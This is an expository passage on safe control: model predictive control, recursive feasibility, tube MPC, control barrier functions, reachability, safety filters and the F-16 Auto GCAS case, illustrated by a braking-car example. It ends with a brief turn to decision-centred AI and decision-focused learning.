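H = g(x, u) + p · f(x, u)

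over the available actions, where f is now the rate at which the state changes. The first term is what the action costs now, and the second is its effect on the cost still to come. Bellman's equation makes the same comparison, but for every state at once. The prices themselves change at the rate −∂H/∂x.

Suppose the car has to stop as quickly as possible, wherever that may be. Each second costs 1, so

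H = 1 − p_d · v − p_v · u

where p_d is the price of distance and p_v the price of speed. The brake setting u appears only in the last term, so the minimum is always at one end of the range: full braking if p_v is positive and coasting if it is negative. The stopping place doesn't matter, so p_d is zero. The price of speed is then constant at 1/b, or 0.2, because each extra metre per second adds a fifth of a second to the stop. It is positive throughout, so the car brakes fully for all four seconds.

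If the car must instead stop exactly at the wall, again as soon as possible, the optimal policy from 60 metres at 20 m/s is to coast for one second and then brake fully for four. Here p_d is 0.05, and p_v starts at −0.05 because more speed would initially save time. p_v rises by 0.05 each second, and the car switches to braking when p_v changes sign after one second. The car is then 40 metres from the wall, exactly on the boundary of the maximal safe set.

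State constraints are harder to include than limits on the action, which only narrow the choice at each instant. Suppose the car can also accelerate at 5 m/s² and starts at rest, 200 metres from the wall. The fastest way to come to rest at the wall is to accelerate for half the distance and brake for the other half, reaching nearly 32 m/s. Under a speed limit of 20 m/s, the car should accelerate for four seconds, hold its speed for six and brake for four. While it holds its speed, p_v is zero and H is the same for every action, so the action has to be found from the speed limit rather than by minimising H.

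The optimality conditions therefore need an additional multiplier for each state constraint while the path is on its boundary. For some constraints, the costates, which measure how the optimal objective changes with the state, jump when the path reaches the boundary. Engineers also have to work out the order in which the path meets and leaves the limits, which is easy with one speed limit but not with a dozen obstacles. They often divide time into steps instead and have a numerical solver choose all the actions together, subject to the constraints.

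### Planning again at every step

A single optimal path is soon out of date, because wind or a slope pushes the system off it. Dynamic programming gives an action for every state, but Rawlings and colleagues consider it impractical for most constrained problems unless there are few state variables. They describe model predictive control (MPC) as a practical way to get the same result, since it works out the action only for the state that the system is actually in. At every step the controller measures the state x and solves this problem:

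minimise over u₀, …, u_{N−1}: g(x₀, u₀) + … + g(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + F(x_N)

subject to

- x₀ = x
- x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) for k = 0, …, N−1
- u_k in U and x_k in X for k = 0, …, N−1
- x_N in X_f

N is the *horizon*, the number of steps in the plan. U is the set of actions that meet the limits, and X is the set of states that meet them. The *terminal cost* F stands in for the cost of everything after the plan ends, and the *terminal set* X_f contains the states in which the plan may end. The controller carries out the first action, u₀, drops the rest of the plan, and solves the problem again from the new state.

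The procedure defines a policy without an explicit rule. In the textbook example, the policy is to apply −0.6x, clamped to between −1 and 1. The policy isn't in general optimal over any fixed period, because each plan ends one step later than the last. The cost can also consist of actual prices, such as those of a factory's raw materials and products. For one such design, whose plans must end at a steady operating point, Rawlings and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of operating at that point. The controller may achieve this by making the plant oscillate.

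### A plan that ends in the safe set

Without the terminal set, MPC can drive the car into the wall. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the controller plans one second ahead with only the constraint that d must not fall below zero. Every brake setting satisfies this constraint, even though the car is already certain to crash.

Requiring the plan to end in the safe set exposes the problem immediately. Even after a second of full braking, the car is moving at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 metres to stop, but it has only 12.5 metres left. No plan meets the terminal constraint, so the solver reports that there is no solution.

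The short-sighted controller can also cause the crash itself. With a cost of u², it coasts from 60 metres to 40, then to 20, and then reaches the wall still moving at 20 m/s, because each one-second plan satisfies the constraint at no cost. With the safe set as its terminal set, the same controller coasts only to 40 metres and then has to brake fully until it stops.

That stop is safe but harsh. It costs 100, while the gentlest stop from 60 metres costs about 59. The terminal set keeps the car from crashing, but good braking also requires a longer horizon or a terminal cost that accounts for the remaining braking. If F were the exact optimal cost of the rest of the trip, even a one-step plan would be optimal, as in Bellman's equation.

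A longer horizon can also make up for a small terminal set. The set of states in which the car stands still in front of the wall is of little use as a safe set on its own, but a planner with a four-second horizon can use it as the terminal set to find every state at 20 m/s or less from which the car can stop. Rawlings and colleagues prove more generally that if the terminal set is controlled-invariant, so is the set of states for which the planning problem has a solution, and that this larger set never shrinks as the horizon grows. *Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026) therefore describes MPC as defining an invariant set implicitly. The solver checks whether a state is in the set each time it looks for a plan, so nobody has to write the set down.

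In MPC, a sequence of actions is "admissible" if it satisfies the constraints of the planning problem. If the terminal set is controlled-invariant and contains no failure state, the first action of an admissible sequence is safe. Without a terminal set, the sequence is only guaranteed to meet the constraints for the N steps of the plan, so its first action may be permitted but not safe.

### Why the next problem also has a solution

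*Recursive feasibility* means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will still have one at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one. Suppose the controller has found actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that meet every limit and lead through the states x₁, …, x_N, with x_N in the terminal set.

1. The controller applies u₀. If the model is exact, the system moves to x₁, as predicted.
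2. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead from there to x_N, and the earlier plan has already shown that they meet every limit.
3. This leaves a plan that is one action too short. Because the terminal set is controlled-invariant, some permitted action leads from x_N to another state in the set. Adding it to the end gives a full plan of N actions.

The new problem therefore has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. For example, from 50 metres and 20 m/s, the car can brake at 3 m/s² for one second and at 5 m/s² for the next. This plan ends 17 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, and the car needs 14.4 metres to stop from that speed. One second later, the controller can keep the second action and add another second of full braking. The new plan ends 7.5 metres from the wall at 7 m/s, and the car then needs 4.9 metres to stop.

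The solver may find a better plan than this one, but the proof only requires that a plan exists. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Safe Mobile Robot* (2025) uses the same argument for robots in continuous time. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) adapts it to controllers that hold an action for M steps before planning again, so the terminal set must be invariant under actions held for that long. Predictive safety filters, which belong to safe control, use similar plans to check another policy's actions.

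The argument also shows that the system reaches its target if, from every state in the terminal set, some action keeps the system in the set and lowers F by at least the cost of that step. The total cost of the plan then falls at every step until the system arrives. *Constrained model predictive control*, a survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), showed that most of the stable designs proposed until then relied on these ingredients.

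### Doing without a terminal set

A suitable terminal set can be hard to find because, according to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), computing controlled-invariant sets is extremely challenging when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear. Without a terminal set, one standard way to get recursive feasibility is to require that the whole set X be controlled-invariant. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) call this very hard to ensure in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*. Even the car example fails this requirement, since not every state in front of the wall is safe.

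Perez and colleagues instead extend the plan by a tail of extra steps and multiply the tail's cost by a weight. In a region near the target, this tail works like a terminal cost. They prove that if an optimal plan is outside the region at the start of the tail, it was outside at every earlier step too. Suppose that each step outside the region costs at least 2, the plan has ten steps before the tail, and the weighted tail costs more than 30 if it starts outside. An optimal plan that is outside the region when the tail starts would then cost at least 20 before the tail and more than 50 in total. So if the optimal plan costs 50 or less, it must reach the region by the start of the tail, although no constraint requires it to.

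A larger weight enlarges the set of starting states that the proof covers, until it includes every state from which the system can get close enough to the target within the horizon. This simplifies the design, because nobody has to construct a terminal set or a controller for it. But the designer still has to show that the tail is long enough for its cost to fall fast enough near the target. The explicit formulas for this length assume a known controller that stabilises the system near the target.

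### Disturbances and tubes

The shift-and-append proof assumes that the system moves exactly as predicted. *Robust* MPC allows for disturbances within known bounds. Suppose wind and slopes can change the car's deceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way. If the car follows its plan without correcting for them, it could be up to 4 metres from its predicted position after four seconds and 16 metres after eight, so a long plan would need a very large margin.

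*Tube* MPC keeps the margin small by planning for corrections. The controller makes a nominal plan as if there were no disturbance, and a simple feedback rule steers the real system back towards it. The real state then stays inside a tube of fixed width around the nominal path. For the real system to meet the original limits, the nominal plan must keep away from the state constraints by the width of the tube and leave enough of the action range for the corrections.

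Suppose the car's feedback rule corrects each error in distance and speed within two one-second steps. The car is then at most half a metre closer to the wall and 1 m/s faster than planned, so the nominal plan has to stop half a metre before the wall. The corrections can add or remove up to 1.5 m/s² of braking, which limits the plan to braking between 1.5 and 3.5 m/s². From 20 m/s, it needs nearly 58 metres. But a car that brakes fully from the start can stop within 45 metres even under the worst disturbance. The tube therefore excludes many states from which the car could have stopped. A gentler feedback rule would leave more braking for the plan but make the tube wider.

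*Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) makes a similar trade-off when choosing the terminal set. Its larger set, computed from sampled models, guarantees recursive feasibility only with a stated confidence. A more conservative set makes the guarantee deterministic within the assumed bounds, but the controller can then start from fewer states. Stochastic MPC relaxes the guarantee further by allowing a small probability of violating a constraint.

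### Soft constraints

If a planning problem has no solution, the controller gets no action. At 39 metres and 20 m/s, a crash is certain, but the car should still brake to soften the impact. Engineers therefore often add a *slack variable* s ≥ 0, which measures the size of the violation. The constraint d ≥ 0 becomes d ≥ −s, and the cost increases by ρ·s. The problem then has a solution at 39 metres, and with a large weight ρ that solution is to brake almost fully.

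*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* describes the same use of slack for the terminal constraint. The slack lets the controller continue when a plan doesn't meet the constraint, and a later plan may meet it again, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Slack allows the plan to violate a hard limit but penalises the violation. If the problem has a solution without slack, a penalty of ρ times the violation leaves that solution unchanged as long as ρ exceeds the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the optimal objective improves as the limit is relaxed. For the car at 50 metres, the multiplier is about 1.4 per metre. With ρ = 2, the plan stops the car at the wall, but with ρ = 1 it brakes gently and stops the car 9.6 metres beyond the wall, because the penalty is too small to outweigh the benefit of gentler braking.

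The smallest penalty weight that keeps the car from hitting the wall also depends on the state. It is 4.6 per metre at 41 metres and 14 at 40.1 metres, and it grows without bound as the car approaches the edge of the safe set, so no finite weight is large enough throughout the set. With ρ = 2, a car at 41 metres hits the wall at about 4 m/s, although it could have stopped. This matters little for a comfort limit, such as the temperature of a room. For a wall, it is better to use the hard constraint whenever the problem has a solution and slack only when it doesn't.

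### What the guarantee depends on

Recursive feasibility is guaranteed only once the controller has found a first plan, so the guarantee does not cover a car that starts at 39 metres. Even with a first plan, the guarantee depends, to different degrees, on the solver, the terminal set and the model.

With nonlinear dynamics, the solver usually can't be sure of finding the best plan, but Rawlings and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. The shifted plan with its added action already meets every constraint, so the controller can start the search from it and keep it if the solver finds nothing better. The total cost still falls at every step, so the system still reaches its target. The software must check that a new plan meets the constraints before using it, since a solver that stops early may return one that doesn't. Whether the solver can finish in time is a separate practical problem.

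A mistake in the terminal set is more serious, because it invalidates the last step of the proof. Suppose the terminal set only requires the car to be at least two seconds from the wall, which is too weak at high speeds. At 95 metres and 30 m/s, the car can still stop. Coasting for one second would bring it to 65 metres, which satisfies the rule, so the controller may choose that plan. The car is then 25 metres short of its stopping distance, and at the next step even full braking breaks the rule. A terminal set learned from data can have the same fault, and *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* notes that a set that is only approximately correct doesn't ensure recursive feasibility.

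The guarantee depends mostly on the model being accurate. Suppose a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, is then certain to crash, but a controller that still uses the dry-road model finds a plan. After one second of full braking, the car is 31.25 metres from the wall at 17.5 m/s. The model gives a stopping distance of 30.6 metres, so the solver still finds a solution. After another second, the car is 15 metres away at 15 m/s, and the solver reports for the first time that no solution exists. Replanning at every step corrects small errors, but it can't prevent the crash once too little distance is left to stop.

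Errors in measuring the state have a similar effect, since the plan then starts from the wrong state. He adds that modelling errors tend to grow over a long horizon, so the long plans that make a simple terminal set sufficient also depend more on the model's accuracy. Tube MPC covers both kinds of error, but only within the bounds the designer has assumed.

This weakens the claim that guarantees must come from outside statistical learning. Kungurtsev and colleagues use the example of a care robot with a new propulsion system, whose behaviour its engineers have not fully identified. A small gyroscopic effect alters its motion, and the robot has to learn this effect while it works. MPC can ensure that the robot's plans respect every limit in the model. Measurements are still needed to establish how far the real robot may deviate from the model, and rare deviations are as hard to sample as rare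 crashes.

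## Safe control: staying where safety can be kept

A terminal set makes an MPC controller safe, but the guarantee covers only that controller. If engineers replace it with a neural network, or a person takes the wheel, they need a new guarantee, even though the wall, the brakes and the states from which the car can stop haven't changed. Safe control avoids this repetition because whether the car can still stop depends on its speed and its distance from the wall, whatever the task. Engineers can work out a safe set once and put a safety filter between the policy and the brakes, so that any policy can drive the car for any task.

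Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking such a filter gets no harder as the policy behind it grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when they update the policy. Testing the policy itself is often impractical. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as extremely improbable only if it happens no more than about once per billion flight hours, and establishing that rate from flying alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of test miles. They add that nobody can list in advance every situation a car may meet, and that learned policies are hard to inspect.

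Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, argue that a guarantee only states the conditions under which a system avoids a particular kind of failure. They are answering the common objection that engineers who offer guarantees are promising absolute safety, which is impossible. For the car, the conditions of the guarantee are that it can brake at 5 m/s², its sensors are right and the wall stays where it is. Engineers call the full list of such conditions the *operational design domain*.

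Hsu and colleagues see the size of the safe set as a bigger difficulty. Early self-driving prototypes, for example, would take the motorway exit after failing to merge into moderate traffic. A good filter therefore needs a safe set close to the maximal one.

### The safety value function

The maximal safe set comes from a value function that records the worst moment of a run instead of adding up rewards or costs. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative in failure states. For the car, it is the distance d to the wall. The *safety value function* is

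V(x) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(xₜ) ]

or the best achievable worst margin over time. If V(x) is at least zero, some policy keeps the margin from ever becoming negative. If V(x) is below zero, every policy fails sooner or later. The maximal safe set therefore consists of exactly the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

The car's margin is smallest where it comes to rest, and full braking makes that margin as large as possible, so V = d − v²/(2b), the spare distance from the braking example. At 20 m/s, V is 10 metres when d is 50 metres and −1 metre when d is 39 metres, which means the car would need one more metre to stop. Lin and colleagues' objection to averages doesn't apply to a minimum, because no number of safe moments can offset a crash.

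The safety value function satisfies its own version of Bellman's equation:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u in U of V(f(x, u)) }

The worst margin from here on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst one still to come. To allow for disturbances, engineers treat the problem as a game in which the controller picks the action that maximises V and an opponent picks the disturbance that minimises it. If wind and slopes can reduce the car's braking by 0.5 m/s², then V = d − v²/9, and the stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 metres to 44.4.

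In continuous time, the equation becomes

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u in U of ∇V(x) · f(x, u) } = 0

where f is now the rate at which the state changes, and the second term is the fastest rate at which any action can raise V. For the car, that rate is −v(1 − u/b), which is at most zero and reaches zero under full braking. The first term, v²/(2b), is never negative, so the equation holds. Because it belongs to a family named after the mathematicians Hamilton and Jacobi, engineers call the method *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use a version with a time limit. They also use the reverse problem, in which the controller tries to reach a set instead of avoiding it, to bring a simulated rocket to its landing pad within one second.

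### Waiting for the boundary

The value function can be used to define a least-restrictive filter. The filter allows a proposed action if it leads to a state with V ≥ 0. Otherwise, the filter applies a fallback policy, which picks the action that maximises V. Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter keeps any policy safe if the system starts in the maximal safe set. Designers can then optimise the policy for its task as if there were no state constraint.

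In this approach, an action is admissible exactly when it is safe. If the policy proposes coasting from 60 metres at 20 m/s, the filter does nothing for one second. At 40 metres, it applies the brakes fully until the car stops.

Borquez and colleagues describe such switching as abrupt and often jittery, because fallback policies tend to use the actuators at their limits. Hobbs and colleagues add that rapid switching wears out machinery and that passengers notice it. One remedy is to replace a rejected action with the nearest safe one. If the controller makes one decision per second and proposes coasting at 50 metres, the car would then brake at 2.35 m/s² instead of 5. But a filter that can act at any instant still doesn't intervene until 40 metres, where full braking is the only safe action left. For a gentler stop, it has to intervene earlier than safety requires.

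### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function h of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the set's boundary. At every instant, the action has to satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly, while at the boundary it may not fall at all. If h always falls at the maximum rate, it shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

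For the car, take h = d − v²/(2b). The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −u, so ḣ = −v + vu/b. Substituting this into the condition and writing a = −u for the acceleration gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1, a car at 60 metres and 20 m/s has h = 20, so its acceleration limit is zero and it may coast. At 50 metres and the same speed, h = 10 and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set because it keeps h constant.

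The least braking that each filter allows at 20 m/s, if it can act at any instant, is:

| Distance | Least-restrictive filter | CBF, α = 4 | CBF, α = 1 | CBF, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50 m | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 42 m | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| 40 m | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The filter starts to brake a coasting car 1/α seconds before it would reach the boundary. With α = 1, the braking builds up from zero at 60 metres to about 3 m/s² after one second and 4 m/s² after two. To brake this smoothly, the filter rejects some safe actions, such as coasting at 50 metres.

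To choose the action, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise over u: (u − u_proposed)²

subject to

- ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)
- u in U

For the car, the filter applies the proposed braking or the minimum in the table, whichever is larger. With several actuators, it finds the safe combination closest to the proposal. In many mechanical systems, ḣ depends linearly on the action. If the limits on the action are also linear, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a small on-board computer can solve in real time. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) adds the task to the same program, using a function that measures how far the system is from its goal, and demonstrates the method on cruise control and lane keeping.

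Hobbs and colleagues describe a working example, the Robotarium, where researchers anywhere can upload code to control a group of small robots. Its operators can't check all the code in advance, so a quadratic program with barrier conditions changes any commands that would make the robots collide.

### Why distance alone is not enough

The distance d to the wall doesn't work as the barrier function, because the braking u has no immediate effect on how fast d changes. With h = d, ḣ is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αd, which the filter can't enforce by choosing u. With α = 1, a car at 20 m/s satisfies the condition until it is 20 metres from the wall, only half the distance it needs to stop. After that, the condition fails whatever the brakes do at that instant.

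Engineers can repair this by treating αd − v as a second barrier function, because its rate of change, u − αv, does depend on the brakes. At the boundary, the car must brake at αv or more. If the brakes can provide only 5 m/s², this is possible at 20 m/s only if α is 0.25 or less. The repaired filter is safe, but it requires the car to be at least 80 metres away at that speed, which is twice its stopping distance.

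A barrier function can also depend on the action in the right way and still be wrong. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish a *candidate* barrier function, which only needs the right sign inside and outside the proposed set, from a *valid* one, whose condition some available action can always satisfy. Suppose an engineer assumes brakes of 10 m/s² and uses h = d − v²/20, but the car can brake at only 5 m/s². With α = 1, the filter lets a car at 20 m/s coast until it is 40 metres away and then brakes gently, although only full braking could still stop it in time. At about 24 metres the filter requires full braking, and immediately afterwards the brakes are too weak to satisfy its condition.

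The opposite mistake only reduces performance. A barrier based on braking at 3 m/s², h = d − v²/6, is valid but excludes a car at 60 metres and 20 m/s. If a disturbance pushes the car into that state, h is about −6.7, and the condition requires h to rise. With α = 1, braking at 4 m/s² is enough to bring the car back towards the set. A car pushed outside the maximal safe set can't recover this way, because it can't regain the lost distance.

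The choice of α also affects safety when a computer sets the brakes at intervals. Suppose it holds each braking level for a second. With α = 4, the filter allows coasting at 45 metres, and a second later the car is at 25 metres and certain to crash. With α = 1 this can't happen. The car's speed never rises during the interval, so h never falls faster than it did at the start, when it fell by at most h per second. In one second the car can therefore lose no more than its spare distance. In general, this argument requires α times the interval to be at most one.

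### Joining reachability and barrier functions

Reachability gives a procedure for finding the maximal safe set, while the barrier condition gives smooth interventions but no procedure for finding the barrier function h. The two can be combined because the safety value function V almost satisfies the barrier condition. According to the continuous-time equation, some action can always keep V from falling, and that action also satisfies the weaker condition V̇ ≥ −αV wherever V is at least zero. In the car example, V and h are the same function.

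"Almost" is needed because V doesn't have a gradient everywhere. For example, if a robot is heading straight for a pillar and can pass it equally well on either side, V has a kink, so the barrier condition isn't defined there.

Choi and colleagues, whose 2021 work Tonkens and Herbert build on, put the allowed rate of decrease into the value function itself. Their *control barrier-value function* is

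B(x) = max over policies of [ min over t from 0 to T of e^{γt} ℓ(xₜ) ]

The growing factor e^{γt} gives later margins more weight, so the actual margin can shrink at a rate of up to γ without lowering the value. The factor is always positive, so it can't change a margin's sign. B is therefore non-negative in exactly the states from which the system can stay safe until time T, whatever γ the designer picks. The filter can use B in place of h in a quadratic program.

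Tonkens and Herbert use this connection to repair faulty barrier functions. Their method, RefineCBF, takes a candidate barrier function as the first guess for the value function and improves it round by round with dynamic programming. They prove that no round makes the result less safe and that the result is valid once the method converges. In simulations, it enlarged overly cautious sets and corrected unsafe ones. The calculation needs a grid over the state space, which in practice limits it to about six state variables. Learned approximations can handle more variables, but it is less clear what they guarantee.

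*Safety with Agency* (2025) combines the two methods in a filter for assisted racing that changes the driver's actions as little as possible. Princeton University reports smoother driving and higher satisfaction than with a filter designed for emergency intervention. This supports intervening early, at least when a person shares control.

### Checking a plan instead of a set

For larger systems, a filter can check each state as the system reaches it instead of storing the whole safe set. A *predictive safety filter* does this by solving the planning problem from MPC, but minimizes only the difference between the plan's first action and the proposed one. If a feasible plan starts with the proposed action, the filter allows that action. If the solver finds no new plan at a later step, the filter can carry out the rest of the previous plan.

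The horizon and terminal set determine how often such a filter intervenes. Suppose the terminal set contains only states in which the car is standing still, and the filter plans in one-second steps. With a five-second horizon, the filter lets a car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the wall, coast for the first second. With a four-second horizon, every plan at that speed has to begin with full braking, even if the wall is a kilometre away. If the terminal set is the maximal safe set, a single step is enough to give the least-restrictive filter.

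The *Simplex architecture* is a simpler design that tries only one plan. A monitor simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback policy, such as full braking. If the simulated car stops in time, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Hobbs and colleagues note that the fallback policy doesn't have to be reliable in every state, or even understandable, as long as the monitor checks each simulated path and the system keeps the last one that passed. The accuracy of the simulation matters more, and errors grow as it runs further ahead.

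Hobbs and colleagues tested four filters on a vehicle commanded to accelerate from rest into an obstacle. Two filters switched to full braking and two used barrier conditions. Within each pair, one filter had a formula for the safe set and the other simulated a fallback policy. The two switching filters behaved almost identically to each other. So did the two barrier filters, which were gentler and slightly more cautious than the switching filters. On this small problem, simulating a good fallback policy worked about as well as having the formula.

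*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) builds a barrier function h by simulating a fixed policy and taking the worst margin along the simulated path. If the simulation runs forever, h is valid for any policy, because following that policy never lowers the worst future margin. For example, a policy that brakes at 3 m/s² gives the cautious barrier d − v²/6. A finite simulation also works if it is long enough to include the worst moment.

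The filter also uses the rate at which h changes with the state, and simulating in time steps can distort that rate. For a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² and then backs away, one-second steps make stopping distance increase by 4 metres per m/s at every speed from 17.5 to 22.5 m/s, when the true rate rises from 3.5 to 4.5. Knoedler and colleagues reduce the error by fitting a smooth curve through the simulated points. On a real quadcopter, a version of the filter that treated model errors as disturbances prevented collisions better than one that assumed the model was accurate. The time needed to solve the filter's quadratic program doesn't depend on the length of the simulation, whereas a predictive filter's solving time typically grows with the cube of the horizon. But a predictive filter can search for a better escape than the fixed policy provides.

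### Shields and governors

If a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the maximal safe set by elimination. It starts with all states that aren't failures, deletes each state from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until no such states are left. The filter then allows an action only if every possible next state is in the resulting set. Researchers often call such a filter a *shield*, particularly when it protects a reinforcement learner during training.

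Suppose a car moves along a row of cells at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or reduce it by one, and it then moves the resulting number of cells. In the first round, the computer deletes three states: speed 3 with no cells or one cell left, and speed 2 with none. In the second, it deletes speed 3 with two cells left, because even slowing down leads to a deleted state. The third round deletes nothing. At speed 3, the shield then forces the car to slow down whenever fewer than six cells are left. A shield can also enforce a rule about the order of events if the designer adds a record of the relevant past events to the state.

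*Governors* come from a different branch of control engineering. Suppose a parking system brings a car to rest at any requested point, and someone requests a point beyond a wall. A *reference governor* changes the request to a point in front of the wall before the request reaches the controller. An *action governor* changes the controller's braking commands instead. In *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers can then modify the controller, or let it learn during operation, without redesigning the governor.

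The governor keeps a simple, well-understood controller in reserve. Offline, an engineer finds state-request pairs for which that controller meets every limit if the request stays fixed. At each step, the governor selects the action closest to the proposed one, from those that meet the present limits and lead to a state in one of these pairs under every disturbance. If there is no such action, the reserve controller takes over with a suitable request. The set of pairs need not be invariant, so the system may leave it for a while, provided it meets every limit in the meantime and eventually returns. This helps when an invariant set is hard to construct or too complicated to store.

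### The common parts

Hsu and colleagues argue that all these methods share a modular structure, although researchers often developed them separately and used different terms. A *monitor* checks whether the proposed action is safe, a *fallback policy* can keep the system safe if the action isn't, and an *intervention rule* determines what the system does instead.

| Filter | Monitor | Fallback | Intervention |
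|---|---|---|---|
| Least-restrictive | Value function after the action | Action that maximises V | Switch at the boundary |
| Control barrier function | Rate of change of h | An action that keeps h from falling too fast | Nearest action that meets the condition |
| Predictive | Search for a plan | Rest of the last plan | Nearest first action with a plan |
| Simplex | Simulation of the fallback | Fixed safety controller | Switch when the simulation fails |
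| Shield | List of surviving states | Any action that stays on the list | Block or replace |
| Action governor | Set of safe state–request pairs | Reserve controller | Nearest action that leads into the set |

Designers can exchange parts between these methods. For instance, a least-restrictive filter intervenes more smoothly with a CBF's intervention rule, and a Simplex monitor can use a fallback policy computed by reachability analysis. But every design needs some policy that keeps the system safe from every state the monitor accepts.

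Combining whole filters is harder. Suppose one filter keeps the car away from a wall ahead and another keeps it from braking too sharply in front of a lorry. Each filter has a safe action on its own, but there may be no action that satisfies both. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways of handling such conflicts in aircraft. One system considers collisions with the ground and with other aircraft together, which gives better manoeuvres but adds considerably to cost and development time. Another keeps its filters separate and deals with the most urgent danger first. This system is easier to check and extend, but the aircraft may leave permitted airspace while avoiding the ground.

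### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. In less than ten seconds, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. An instructor in another aircraft was making a third call for the student to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up. Hobbs, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had been in service on F-16s since autumn 2014.

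Auto GCAS is a Simplex filter with a human pilot as the policy. It repeatedly predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. A more flexible manoeuvre could sometimes start later, but engineers can test a fixed one in advance and pilots know what to expect.

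Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from these choices that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare wouldn't be a nuisance. To meet the same standard, the car's barrier filter would need an α of at least about 0.67.

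The Arizona recovery shows that a filter can save an aircraft when the policy has failed completely. It is weaker evidence for filters that solve quadratic programs or use a computed value function, since Auto GCAS does neither. In a real machine, even a sound filter is one factor among several in the estimated risk. Hess and colleagues describe how safety standards multiply the rate of hazardous behaviour by the chances that it leads to a critical event, that nothing brings the event under control, and that severe harm follows. A filter reduces the chance that the event stays out of control. If it controls nine out of ten events that would otherwise be uncontrollable, the total risk falls to a tenth.

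That reduction lasts only while the filter is on. In a psychological study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

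## Decision-centred AI: a separate layer that selects and authorises actions

A safety filter needs a point where it can check a proposed action. In Auto GCAS, that point lies between the pilot's commands and the aircraft. The language-model systems that Sun criticises have no such point, because a single model call both chooses the action and writes the output. Engineers therefore can't inspect the choice or attach a rule that excludes certain actions.

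Supporters of decision-centred AI want a separate layer that selects and authorises actions. They argue that even an accurate prediction leaves a decision to be made, as when a school knows which pupils are likely to drop out but still has to choose what to do for them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed results from systems meant to guide such choices. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings suggested that they had little or no effect on pupils' success. In a randomised pilot of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. But at Georgia State University, a data-driven protocol for advising students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

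Researchers have pursued the idea in three ways. Decision-focused learning trains a predictive model on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. Sun's decision-centric design uses an explicit rule to choose the action instead of leaving that choice to the language model's output. Runtime governance checks whether an action is admissible at execution time.

### Training a model on its decisions

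In the usual arrangement, *predict-then-optimise*, a model predicts the unknown quantities and a solver finds the best action as if the predictions were correct. Suppose a van can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a back road, which today would take 28. A forecast of 31 minutes for the back road is only three minutes off, but it sends the van down the main road, which is two minutes slower. If the forecast were 10 minutes, it would be 18 minutes off, but the van would take the back road and lose no time.

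*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a similar example with data. One route costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on an observed variable x. The straight line that best fits the data puts the switch between routes at x = 4, but it should be near x = 1. Another line fits much worse overall but gives nearly optimal decisions, because it reaches a cost of 1 near x = 1.

Decision-focused learning therefore scores a prediction by its *regret*, the extra cost of acting on it:

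ℓ(ĉ, c) = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

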